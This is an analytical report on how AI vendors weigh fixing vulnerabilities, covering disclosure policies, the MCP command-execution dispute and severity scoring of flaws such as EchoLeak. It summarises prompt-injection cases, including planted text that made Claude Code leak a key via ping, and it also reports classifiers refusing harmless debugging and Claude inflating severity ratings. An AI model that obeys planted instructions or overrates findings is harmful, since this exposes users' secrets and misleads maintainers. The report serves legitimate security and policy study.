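Waiting for the next model is a good plan only if that model lacks the flaw. Google's models kept following instructions written in invisible text from the Bard era until at least November 2025. If a flaw persists through three models that each last 120 days, and the vendor decides against repairing it each time, the vendor loses 360 to avoid one repair costing 170, assuming the repair would have carried over to the later models.

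Some repairs make the product worse. Taking longer to build them doesn't reduce this cost, which starts on the day of release and lasts as long as the repair is in place. In the first row of the table, the open flaw costs the vendor $250 a day. If the repair would lose the vendor more than $250 a day in sales, the vendor is better off leaving the flaw open, even if the repair costs nothing to build. Removing images from Copilot Chat made the product worse, but GitHub evidently thought the repair worthwhile.

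Anthropic accepted a similar loss with Fable 5. The classifiers that guard the model block requests unless they look very clearly safe, which the company calls a safety margin, so they refuse some harmless work, such as ordinary debugging. Anthropic made the margin larger than for its earlier models, although it says it would prefer to allow many of the blocked uses. It presumably expected misuse of a capable hacking tool to hurt it more than annoyed customers would.

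### Whether disclosure costs vendors money

News of a flaw may lower a vendor's share price even if no customer sues. Telang and Wattal (2007) tested this for ordinary software in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*. They used an event study, which compares a share's movement around a piece of news with the movement expected from the market as a whole. On average, a vendor's shares lost about 0.6% when newspapers or industry sources reported a vulnerability. Small vendors, vendors in competitive markets and vendors with severe flaws lost more.

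Telang and Wattal found that a vendor's shares fell further when it had no patch ready at the time of disclosure. A vendor can avoid this extra loss by fixing the flaw before the news comes out. We learn little about repair from the average drop in share price, because a vendor may suffer it whether or not it has a fix. The average drop could even encourage a vendor to keep flaws quiet.

Later work makes the size of the effect doubtful. *Measuring the Cost of Software Vulnerabilities*, which compared share prices with a neural network's predictions, found that it varied greatly between software industries. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, studied companies hit by cyber incidents between 2012 and 2022. Their shares fell by 0.89% on average, which looked highly significant under the usual test. But similar companies' shares tend to move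 together, and news of an attack makes prices more volatile. After correcting for both, the researchers could no longer distinguish the average fall from chance. Data breaches were an exception, with an average loss of 1.3%.

These companies were mostly victims of attacks rather than makers of flawed software, so the study doesn't directly contradict Telang and Wattal. But it weakens their result, because software companies' shares also move together, and the correction that Maréchal and colleagues used for this dates from 2010, after Telang and Wattal's paper. In *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (2025), 54 companies that reported a serious cyber incident to US regulators had an average return of −3.07% around the announcement. Technology companies did no worse than others. The companies had judged these incidents important to investors, so a privately reported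 flaw that nobody has exploited would probably have a much smaller effect.

There is even less evidence on AI. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average loss of 21% after AI incidents, but it covers only five US companies, and a fall that large probably has other causes too. The best-known case is Alphabet, which lost about $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made a factual error in a promotional video. *When AI Fails, What Works?* notes that the fall coincided with growing criticism of Alphabet's technical readiness in AI. Investors may have reacted to fears that the company was falling behind, in which case fixing Bard's error faster would hardly have reassured them.

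None of these studies measures what a company loses when a researcher publishes a weakness in its AI model. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in the years the studies cover. For the largest listed companies, a single incident may be too small for investors to notice. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Allmendinger and colleagues suggest Amazon's size as one explanation. They also cite Jiang and colleagues, who found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. A general warning in an annual report might therefore protect a company's share price even if the company never fixes the flaw.

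Courts and regulators can impose larger costs. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute this and similar changes to outside pressure rather than to anything the companies disclosed to investors.

### Where the model breaks down

Vendors don't know *L*. A customer whose coding agent has leaked a key through an internet lookup may never notice, and a fraud victim seldom knows which model wrote the message. Most reports come from researchers who demonstrate an attack, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it happens. In the worked example, a vendor that thinks *k* is 1 when it is 4 plans a 120-day repair instead of a 60-day one. With the fixed cost included, that vendor doesn't repair the flaw at all. Real losses also seldom build up steadily. There may be no harm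 for months, and then one attack that costs more than all the repairs the vendor put off.

The cost of fixing can be just as uncertain. Under the formula 3600/*t*, the vendor can always buy a faster repair, but Anthropic expects some jailbreaks to exploit a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch. If nobody knows how to repair a flaw quickly, adding engineers may not speed up the work.

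The model fits some of what Arora and colleagues observed. Vendors patched severe vulnerabilities sooner, and disclosure sped up patching. But open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones, although many open-source projects have no sales to lose. Maintainers may care about their users or their standing among other programmers, neither of which appears in a company's accounts. One could include these motives in *a*, but then it couldn't be measured from financial data.

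The model also treats a company as one decision-maker. In practice, the security team receives the report, the product team repairs the flaw and loses time for new features, and the legal and sales departments deal with angry customers. Suppose the product team pays the whole cost of fixing but bears only a tenth of the company's share of the loss. For that team, *a* is 0.025 instead of 0.25, and the best fix time is about 380 days, which is longer than the product's life. Even without the fixed cost of 50, the team would leave the flaw open, although the company as a whole would be better off fixing it on day 120.

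## Which reports vendors accept as vulnerabilities

A vendor weighs the cost of a repair only after accepting the report. Many reports are never accepted, because the vendor has no channel for receiving them, excludes that kind of flaw, or replies that the product works as intended.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the published reporting policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the vendors from the market research firm Gartner's product lists, so the sample covers well-known products better than niche ones. They looked for policies in the contact files that websites publish for security researchers, on bug bounty platforms and through web searches. They found 168 documents and extracted 422 passages about AI. Two of the researchers independently labelled the same 100 passages, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 means they agreed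 no more often than chance and 1 means they always agreed. One researcher then labelled the rest.

The researchers found no way to report a flaw to 96 vendors (36%). Another 40% run bug bounties, 16% accept reports without paying, and the remaining 8% give little more than a contact address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mention AI risks in their policies. Among companies that make models, 48% mention AI and only 8% have no reporting channel, while 68% of data science platforms have none. Someone who finds a flaw in a famous chatbot can therefore usually report it, but published policies don't show what vendors do with the reports.

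### What is in scope

The table shows how often the policies accept or exclude some of the main kinds of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of data access, authorisation or authentication | 19 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (planting bad examples in training data) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
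| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages are based on few policies. If two more vendors accepted jailbreaks instead of excluding them, the share accepting them would rise from 27% to 45%. The percentages also leave out vendors that don't mention the flaw, which for jailbreaks is about 250 of the 264. Still, the difference between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance.

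Vendors mostly accept reports of flaws that threaten their customers' data or their own property. Google, for example, accepts reports of model extraction because its models contain "sensitive intellectual property." The cost model predicts this, because the vendor bears much of the loss from a stolen model and little of the loss from a jailbreak. But security teams also know how to check for unauthorised access, which may matter just as much.

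The policies leave out many of the harms that reach the news. Piao and colleagues matched 47 of the vendors to 320 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. About 41% of the cases involved discrimination, toxic content or misinformation, but only 5% of vendors accept reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on press coverage, so it probably overstates the share of harms that make good news stories, and it would miss attacks that vendors quietly stopped.

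Eight vendors say they need to see a demonstrable impact before they accept a flaw, and five exclude problems that nobody can reproduce consistently. A finder can sometimes overcome these objections with better evidence, but not when a vendor excludes expected behaviour, as seven do, or flaws it can't patch, as two do. Another four accept the risk because they consider it low. Google says it excludes jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and because complete mitigation may be infeasible. The first reason is weak when the user wants the output to harm somebody else.

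Acceptance usually makes a report eligible for a reward. Of the 33 bug bounty programs with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 pay the same for AI flaws as for ordinary flaws of equal severity, nine generally pay more, and four pay less. No program pays more for an AI flaw than it does for the most serious ordinary flaws.

### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. The counts don't quite match the 48 policies that mention AI, so they are best read as approximate.

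The researchers call 46 vendors proactive, though the word is generous for some of them. Nine, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, publish detailed rules for AI reports. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, add AI products or flaws to their existing lists with little explanation. The other eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, had no formal programme for AI issues when the researchers collected the policies, but they took reports through a separate channel without paying for them.

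The 115 silent vendors accept vulnerability reports but haven't updated their policies to cover AI. They may still accept reports about AI vulnerabilities. Cursor, for example, is one of these vendors and has patched a prompt injection that let attackers run programs through its coding agent.

The remaining 103 vendors are classed as restrictive, but only seven of them explicitly refuse AI reports. The other 96 are the vendors with no channel, many of which may be young companies that haven't set one up yet.

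Policies can also lag years behind research. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor stated that it accepted such reports until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Vendors added prompt injection to their policies much faster.

### The Model Context Protocol case

Even a vendor with detailed rules can reject a report because the product works as designed. Anthropic did this with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard it released in 2024 for connecting AI models to tools and data. To use a tool on the same computer, an application starts a small program called a server by passing a command to MCP's code, which has the operating system run it. The command runs even if it doesn't start a valid server, and the application gets an error message only afterward.

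This is safe if the programmer wrote the command but dangerous if the application lets a stranger supply it, because the stranger can then run any program. In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reported that the company's researchers had run commands on six live services this way. OX confirmed 7,374 vulnerable servers on the public internet, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, so the 200,000 in the title is an estimate. OX sells a product that detects the problem.

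The researchers had asked Anthropic to change MCP itself. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes two options. Developers could list the permitted commands in advance and let users choose only from that list. Alternatively, MCP could run arbitrary commands only if developers had set a flag whose name makes the danger obvious.

Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and the design "a secure default" in the reply that flyingpenguin quotes (stdio is the local connection). It didn't object when OX said it would publish. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that Anthropic's only apparent action was to advise developers, in its security guidance, to use these connections with caution.

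Other companies gave similar answers. LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, replied that the application's author must check input from untrusted sources. Cursor pointed out that its users have to approve any change to the file that lists MCP servers. Google called the behaviour in Gemini CLI a known issue and planned no fix in the near term.

OX therefore had to pursue the affected products one at a time, and made more than 30 reports. It notified LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI workflows, on 11 January 2026 and got its first direct acknowledgement 66 days later. OX lists ten products with CVE identifiers, though one identifier appears twice. Three of the ten are marked as patched, six as "reported" and one as "warning." SecurityWeek wrote that the research had led to more than ten patched vulnerabilities, which doesn't match this list.

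Anthropic has a reasonable argument for refusing to call this a vulnerability in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Code that starts other programs has to run commands. Under the MCP project's security policy, the local connection "is not a sandbox," meaning it doesn't try to contain a malicious program, so whoever starts a server has to trust it. The policy does accept reports about code that outsiders can reach through MCP's remote connections, but strangers got into LangFlow through its own settings page rather than through those connections.

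Continuing to allow arbitrary commands by default is harder to defend. Anthropic and the companies that agree with it argue that a universal standard shouldn't restrict what developers can run, according to bdtechtalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. OX's research lead, Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, replies that MCP could block these commands by default and let developers turn them on with a flag. Developers would keep the flexibility, although existing applications that rely on arbitrary commands would need updating. The change would also protect developers who don't realise the setting is dangerous, and OX found many of them.

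OX overstates what some of its other proposals would achieve. It suggests that a list of allowed commands inside MCP would immediately protect every product built on it. But Flowise, another workflow tool, already had such a list, and OX got around it by using an allowed command that could run others. Amazon Q's exemption for `find` had the same defect. A list would have to specify the whole command, including its options. A flag wouldn't help if a developer set it carelessly.

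### Whether a design choice can be a vulnerability

The MCP case is part of a wider dispute over what vendors should accept. One view is that only the result matters, so a product has a vulnerability if an attacker can read private data, whether the attack uses a database command or a sentence addressed to a language model. Because 82% of vendors have no specific policy for AI flaws, Piao and colleagues think most vendors take this view, though some of those without a policy may not have considered the question.

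The security researcher Michael Bargury rejects this approach for many prompt injections in mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025). Bargury argues that prompt injection can't be fixed, so a vendor that blocks one prompt and announces a fix gives users a false sense of security when another prompt will work, often on the same day. In Bargury's view, a successful injection therefore shows a choice the vendor made between power and risk, and customers should hear about it. Bargury still wants researchers to report mistakes privately when they concern the agent's architecture rather than a particular prompt.

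Many flaws in coding agents count as vulnerabilities whether they are judged by their result or by an architectural cause. In Rehberger's attack on Claude Code, planted text made the agent send out a secret key with `ping`. The attack exposed private data, and its cause was architectural because Claude Code could run `ping` without asking the user. Anthropic could remove that permission whatever the planted text said. If it had blocked only Rehberger's wording, another wording would have leaked the key. A useful report therefore describes how planted text can lead to harm and includes the prompt only as proof.

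Judging a flaw by its results works less well when many products share a cause. A model that obeys invisible text exposes no data until somebody connects it to a mailbox or a set of files. By that standard, each product that connects it may have a vulnerability, but the model doesn't. The same reasoning puts the flaw in LangFlow rather than in MCP. This approach correctly shows who has been exposed, but it gives the company best placed to protect everybody a reason to do nothing.

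Accepting only reports of broken security properties would also exclude most jailbreaks. The jailbreak reported in Fable 5 let people misuse the model without exposing any customer's data, yet Anthropic took it seriously enough to train a new classifier. Under that narrower rule, Anthropic would have had no reason to look at the report.

Bargury's approach handles shared causes better, but a vendor can call almost any flaw a tradeoff. One test is whether a similar product offers the same feature without the flaw. By that test, Antigravity and Devin did not need to load images from untrusted sites, because Amp works without loading them. Devin's open internet access is more plausibly a real tradeoff.

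Bargury also compares prompt injections to malware, which researchers share publicly as soon as they can. This comparison is less convincing because researchers usually share a hash, a fingerprint that lets scanners recognise a malicious file but can't infect anyone. A published prompt is a working attack that anyone can copy, and a hash of it is useless once an attacker changes a word. Publishing every successful prompt would therefore help attackers more, and defenders less, than sharing malware hashes does. Customers can learn that an agent is risky without seeing the exact prompt.

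### Reporting flaws that aren't security bugs

People whose reports aren't about security may need a different channel. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, accepts three in its main bug bounty and sends content violations elsewhere. OpenAI has one form for harmful content and another for vulnerabilities. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed, or which one to use for a given flaw. Many people post their jailbreaks on social media instead.

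In 2025, Longpre and others called for standard flaw reports, legal protection for people who test AI systems, and a way to send each report to everyone affected. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to standardize the reports and distribute them. It accepts reports of any flaw or incident, including biased or harmful answers that don't violate a security property.

The person reporting a problem first answers a few questions about its type, and FLARE-AI's form then shows only the relevant fields. Of the 17 to 30 fields, six are required. The form produces a report in a standard format that software can read. They can download the report and send it themselves, without FLARE-AI storing anything, or have FLARE-AI send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. Sending it to several recipients would particularly help with a jailbreak that works on many companies'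 models.

The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The security researchers among them tried the form by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the team changed the design in response. Developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also took part. This is good evidence that people can use the form and that its intended recipients are interested, but showing that it speeds up repair would require following reports after they arrive. A developer that excludes jailbreaks can still reject a well-written report of one.

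Incident databases accept a wide range of problems, and some let finders publish their findings. This creates a public record even if the vendor rejects the report, but the database's operators can't repair the product.

### Legal protection for people who test AI

A finder may also keep quiet for fear of being sued or prosecuted. Some vendors offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found such a clause in 67% of policies that mention AI, compared with 18% of those that don't. Companies with thorough policies are more likely both to mention AI and to offer a safe harbour, so this doesn't show that adding AI to a policy leads to better protection. The 96 vendors without a reporting channel publish no reporting rules for a tester to follow.

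Vendors' testing policies can be hard to interpret. One vendor prohibits any action that "could potentially harm our LLM systems," and a tester can't know in advance whether a jailbreak would count. Many policies require testers to obey all applicable laws without naming any. Vendors' promises not to sue commonly cover only testing that the policy allows, so a vendor that excludes jailbreaks may also leave people who look for them unprotected. Such a promise doesn't stop the vendor from closing a tester's account.

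A vendor can give permission only on its own behalf. When OX ran commands on six live services, permission from Anthropic wouldn't have protected it against the companies that operated them. A vendor also can't exempt testers from criminal law. Child sexual abuse material is the hardest case, because possessing it can be a crime regardless of intent. Testing whether an image model will produce it could break the law if the test succeeds, and so could attaching the result to a report. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues reviewed, only the AI Incident Database had guidance on such material. FLARE-AI also includes guidance, but no reporting form can give a tester legal immunity.

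## How severity scores decide what is fixed first

After accepting a report, a vendor usually rates the flaw's severity and works on the most severe flaws first. Most of the software industry uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. The current version, 4.0, came out on 1 November 2023, according to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Many vendors still publish scores under version 3.1, from 2019, which has arithmetic that is easier to follow.

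### How CVSS works

A scorer using version 3.1 picks a value for each of eight inputs. Four describe how easy the attack is: whether it works over a network, whether it depends on conditions the attacker can't control, what access the attacker needs beforehand, and whether another person has to take part. Three describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity (whether an attacker can alter data) and availability, each rated none, low or high. The last input, scope, is whether the damage reaches beyond the systems the flawed component controls.

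Each value has a fixed weight. An attack over a network counts 0.85, for instance, while one that requires touching the machine counts 0.2. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* combines the weights like this:

Exploitability = 8.22 × vector × complexity × privileges × interaction

Damage = 1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)

Impact, if scope is unchanged = 6.42 × damage

Impact, if scope is changed = 7.52 × (damage − 0.029) − 3.25 × (damage − 0.02)¹⁵

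The CVSS base score is the sum of exploitability and impact, multiplied by 1.08 if the scope is changed. It is capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. A flaw with no impact scores 0, no matter how easy the attack is. Scores from 4.0 count as medium, from 7.0 as high and from 9.0 as critical. CVSS 4.0 has similar inputs but replaces the formula with a ranking of groups of similar flaws.

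The base score leaves out whether attackers are already using the flaw, how much a particular customer depends on the product, and how hard the repair is. Scorers can adjust for the first two with optional inputs, but NVD publishes only base scores. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) from FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, the version 4.0 base score is calculated using the worst case for any optional input the scorer left out. A flaw that nobody has ever exploited can therefore score as high as one that attackers use every day.

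### Scoring EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let a stranger extract private data by sending an email. It has two official severity scores, one from Microsoft and one from NVD, both under CVSS version 3.1 (GCVE, 2025).

| Input | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network (0.85) | Network (0.85) |
| Attack complexity | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) |
| Privileges required | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
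| User interaction | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | High (0.56) | High (0.56) |
| Integrity | Low (0.22) | None (0) |
| Availability | None (0) | None (0) |
| Exploitability | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Impact | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| **Base score** | **9.3 (critical)** | **7.5 (high)** |

The two scorers disagree on only two inputs, scope and integrity. Changing scope alone would raise NVD's score from 7.5 to 8.6, and changing integrity alone would raise it to 8.2. Either answer on scope is defensible. Copilot took data from the employee's mail and files, which are separate systems if we think of Copilot as an add-on. But Copilot already had permission to read them, so we could also treat all three as one system.

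Both scorers chose "none" for user interaction, presumably because the employee didn't have to click on anything. But the attack worked only if the employee asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. The official CVSS examples include a comparable attack, in which a web page contains malicious code, and count visiting the page as user interaction. If asking Copilot a question also counts, Microsoft's score drops to 8.2 and NVD's to 6.5. Scorers who agree on every fact about EchoLeak could rate it anywhere from medium to critical.

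Published severity scores can't have decided how fast Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, because Microsoft finished the repair in May 2025 and the public record appeared in June. Any rating that affected the repair was internal.

### Scoring a jailbreak

A jailbreak is harder to score. Suppose one gets a chatbot to write code for attacking other people's software, and the jailbreak works in one attempt out of twenty. Two of the scoring inputs are clear, because the jailbreak works over a network and no other person has to take part, but the remaining inputs are less clear.

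In CVSS 3.1, attack complexity is either low or high. An attack with a 5% success rate is hard to classify, because any one attempt will probably fail but the attacker can keep trying. If the attempts are independent and the vendor doesn't block the account, 45 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. Version 4.0 has a separate input, called attack requirements, for attacks that may need several attempts. Its only values are "none" and "present," so an attack that works 5% of the time could get the same value as one that works 95% of the time.

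This can affect prompt injections too. GCVE's *CWE-1427* listing includes a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools that let a crafted prompt run code without the user's consent. Amazon scored it 8.1 (high) under version 3.1, with high complexity. Under version 4.0, Amazon scored the same flaw 9.2 (critical), with low complexity and attack requirements present.

It is even less clear how to score the jailbreak's impact. The table shows the version 3.1 score under three interpretations, assuming the attacker needs no special access.

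| How the scorer treats the harm | Low complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|
| No data was exposed or altered, so no impact | 0 | 0 |
| The model broke its maker's rules, so low integrity impact | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Damage to the software later attacked counts in full | 10.0 | 9.0 |

The first interpretation is closest to the definitions, which concern the data and services of the systems involved. The third is hard to defend because the attacker still has to break into somebody else's software, and the flaw that allows this gets its own score. But a score of 0 would put the jailbreak at the bottom of the queue, even though it might help someone attack thousands of people. None of the inputs covers harm to people with no connection to the vendor's systems.

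### Other ways to rank flaws

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a published vulnerability within the next 30 days. Its machine-learning model uses the vendor, the age of the flaw, online mentions and any published attack code to update the estimates daily. Security teams choose a cutoff and deal with everything above it. Empirical Security, which builds the model, announced version 5 for 15 June 2026 in *EPSS V5 Is Here*. The company reports that version 5 scores 0.633 on how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A perfect model would score 1 and random guessing about 0.025.

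EPSS is much less useful for AI weaknesses than for ordinary software. It covers only vulnerabilities with CVE identifiers, which excludes most jailbreaks and any report that is still private. It is also trained on attacks that sensors have detected, and a sensor that recognises malicious code may well miss a malicious request written in ordinary English. On 16 November 2026, EPSS gave EchoLeak a 7.2% chance of exploitation within 30 days, higher than about 94% of vulnerabilities, even though Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers 18 months earlier and customers had nothing to patch. EPSS is better suited to a bug in an AI framework's file loader.

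Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), developed at Carnegie Mellon University, replaces the number with a decision tree. CISA's version has four steps, which Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, describe:

- whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, or a demonstration is public
- whether attackers can automate the attack
- whether it gives them partial or total control of the component or its information
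- how much the organisation's work and public well-being depend on the affected system

The answers lead to one of four outcomes. "Track" and "Track*" both mean fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, but "Track*" also calls for closer monitoring. "Attend" means fixing it sooner than normal, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible. CISA's entries from October 2026 use version 2.0.3.

For EchoLeak, CISA recorded no known exploitation, an attack that can be automated, and total technical impact. It first rated the impact partial, then changed this within three days, according to the change log in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). CISA's entry leaves out the fourth step, which each organisation has to complete for itself, so two organisations can reach different outcomes for the same flaw.

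OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security flaws, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for agents. It released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and adjusts it for factors such as how independently the agent acts and what tools it can use (*OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*). OWASP intends the score to help organisations decide whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or switch it off. The adjustment would give different scores to an agent that can only summarise a page and one that can also send money, even if both follow the same planted instructions.

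### How much scorers disagree

The disagreement over EchoLeak is typical. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 196 people who use CVSS at work each scored four of eight ordinary software flaws. For each of the five flaws on which the researchers compared scope, about 60% rated it "unchanged" and 40% rated it "changed". One participant wrote that asking ten people about scope gets "10 coin tosses." For malicious code stored on a web page, 58% said that a user had to take part, which matches the official examples, and agreement was barely better than chance.

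Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave at least one a different severity. Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 (43%) had changed. The researchers had picked flaws and inputs that experts found troublesome, and two of the four flaws in the second round were missing precautions rather than proper vulnerabilities, so ratings of routine flaws probably change less often. But prompt injections raise the same questions about scope and user interaction, so scorers are unlikely to agree on them more often.

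People who had used CVSS for longer were no more accurate, but those who consulted the official documents during scoring did better. About 30% of participants had never read them. This suggests that clearer rules with worked AI examples could reduce disagreement, as long as scorers consult them.

Different scoring systems disagree even more than different people do. Koscinski and colleagues applied CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and an exploitability index to 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities from 2024, and only five ranked in the top 100 under all four. Measures of agreement between the systems were close to zero, partly because the researchers divided each scale into equal bands and EPSS puts nearly every flaw in the lowest one. Comparing rankings avoids this problem, and it showed weak to moderate agreement between some pairs of systems. Some disagreement is also reasonable because the systems measure different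 things, and a very damaging flaw can still attract no attackers.

### Claude's ratings and maintainers' ratings

AI models now produce severity ratings too. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic uses Claude to find vulnerabilities in open-source software and publishes a ledger of the results. In September 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' for findings that had both. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way, so the maintainers gave a lower rating to at least 44% of the findings Claude had rated high or critical.

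These are flaws in ordinary software, but any vendor that lets a model rate incoming reports could have the same problem. When nine out of ten findings are rated high or critical, the ratings hardly help anyone decide what to fix first. Ratings also affect who hears about a flaw first, because Anthropic (2026) considers severity when it contacts maintainers.

Neither set of ratings is necessarily right. A maintainer may know that attackers can't reach the faulty code, but may also prefer a low rating because it brings less pressure. The ledger doesn't give the CVSS inputs, so outsiders can't tell which of them explain the different ratings. Garrity suspects that Claude got only generic instructions for rating severity. Claude rated the findings before any outside review, and the comparison leaves out those that maintainers never rated. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells data for deciding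 which vulnerabilities to fix first, so it benefits when customers distrust free ratings, though the figures come from Anthropic's ledger.

### Do high scores predict attacks or faster repairs?

A common rule is to fix every vulnerability with a severity score of 7 or more. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* tested this rule on about 239,000 published vulnerabilities. The rule selected 50.7% of them and caught 74.6% of those that attackers exploited in the next 30 days. Choosing the same number at random would have caught 50.7% of the exploited vulnerabilities, so the rule was only about 1.5 times as good as chance. EPSS version 4 caught roughly as many as the rule did by selecting 6% of the vulnerabilities.

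Empirical Security makes money from EPSS, and the test measures what EPSS is trained to predict. Koscinski and colleagues are more critical of EPSS. They found that only 19.9% of 1,226 vulnerabilities on the US government's list of exploited flaws had reached an EPSS score of 50% before joining the list, and 22.4% had no earlier score. Of the 600 Microsoft flaws, 12 of the 13 that were exploited had CVSS scores of 7 or more, but so did over half of all 600, so catching most of the exploited ones was easy. A 50% cutoff is also very strict for EPSS, since EchoLeak's 7.2% puts it in the top 6%. The study's EPSS scores end in December 2024, before versions 4 and 5.

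All these tests concern customers choosing which published fixes to install. A vendor that receives a private report has to decide whether to build a fix, usually before there is any evidence of attacks. CVSS is more useful at that stage because a scorer needs only a description of the flaw.

There is less evidence on whether higher scores lead to faster repairs. Arora and colleagues found that vendors of ordinary software patched severe vulnerabilities sooner, but this doesn't show that the scores were the reason, because engineers may recognise a dangerous flaw without one. The AI cases follow no clear pattern. Anthropic fixed the 7.1-rated `ping` flaw within two weeks, while Microsoft took months to fix EchoLeak and Omi's maintainers left a report scored 10 waiting. These cases show that a high score doesn't guarantee a quick fix, but they can't rule out an effect of scores because the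 repairs differed in difficulty.

A better test would compare flaws just above and just below a severity cutoff at the same vendor. If a company sets a shorter deadline for high-severity flaws, those scoring 7.0 should be fixed sooner than those scoring 6.9, even though they are about equally dangerous. The test would work only if nobody had adjusted scores to move flaws across the cutoff.

### When rewards and time limits depend on the score

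People have good reasons to push for a higher or lower severity score, because it can affect both the finder's reward and the deadline for a fix. Suppose a vendor pays $10,000 for a critical flaw, $4,000 for a high one and $1,000 for a medium one, and gives its engineers 14, 30 and 90 days to fix them. At Microsoft's score of 9.3 (critical), EchoLeak's finder would get $10,000 and the engineers would have 14 days. NVD's score of 7.5 (high) would mean $4,000 and 30 days. If asking Copilot a question counts as user interaction, NVD's score falls to 6.5 (medium), which would mean $1,000 and 90 days.

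The finder would therefore argue that the scope changed, while the product team would argue that it didn't and that a user had to take part, and both could do so honestly. Piao and colleagues list disputes over severity among the frustrations that studies of bug hunters consistently report. Such a dispute can also delay a repair directly if nobody starts work until the vendor decides the score.

Scorers sometimes decide on a score first and then choose the inputs that produce it. One participant in the study by Wunder and colleagues thought a flaw deserved a low score and selected a physical attack vector to get it, calling the choice arbitrary. That person had no reward or deadline at stake in the survey, and more people are likely to do the same when money is involved.

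Vendors don't always push scores down, though. Microsoft rated EchoLeak higher than NVD did, but it had finished the repair before it published the score, so the high rating put no time pressure on its engineers.

Publishing every input along with the score would at least limit arguments to the inputs in dispute, such as scope. It would also help if the people who score a flaw didn't work for the team that has to fix it. When a repair is easy, such as removing a command from a list, the vendor can make it before agreeing on the score or deciding on the reward.

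### Whether AI needs its own score

The jailbreak example is the best argument for a separate AI score. CVSS has no good way to record how often an attack works or how much it harms outsiders, and a scorer who follows the definitions may have to give a dangerous jailbreak a score of 0. Supporters of AIVSS add that the same flaw is more serious when an agent acts without supervision.

But a vendor's engineers also have ordinary bugs to fix, and two unrelated scales make it harder to compare those bugs with AI flaws. CVSS can also be extended instead of replaced. SecurityWeek reports that version 3.1 introduced a standard way to add inputs for particular sectors, such as privacy and health care, while keeping the official ones, and that version 4.0 added inputs for safety and for attacks that can spread automatically. However, some of these additions are supplementary inputs, which don't change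 the score.

AIVSS builds on CVSS 4.0 and is meant to combine the advantages of both, but it may count the same danger twice. CVSS already gives a higher score to an agent that acts without approval, because no user has to take part, and a higher impact score to an agent with powerful tools. Each new input also gives scorers something else to disagree about. Researchers differ on whether combining scores helps. In *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026) compared four systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015. They found that the systems disagreed strongly and suggested a combined score. Koscinski and colleagues warn that combining scores may just amplify the noise.

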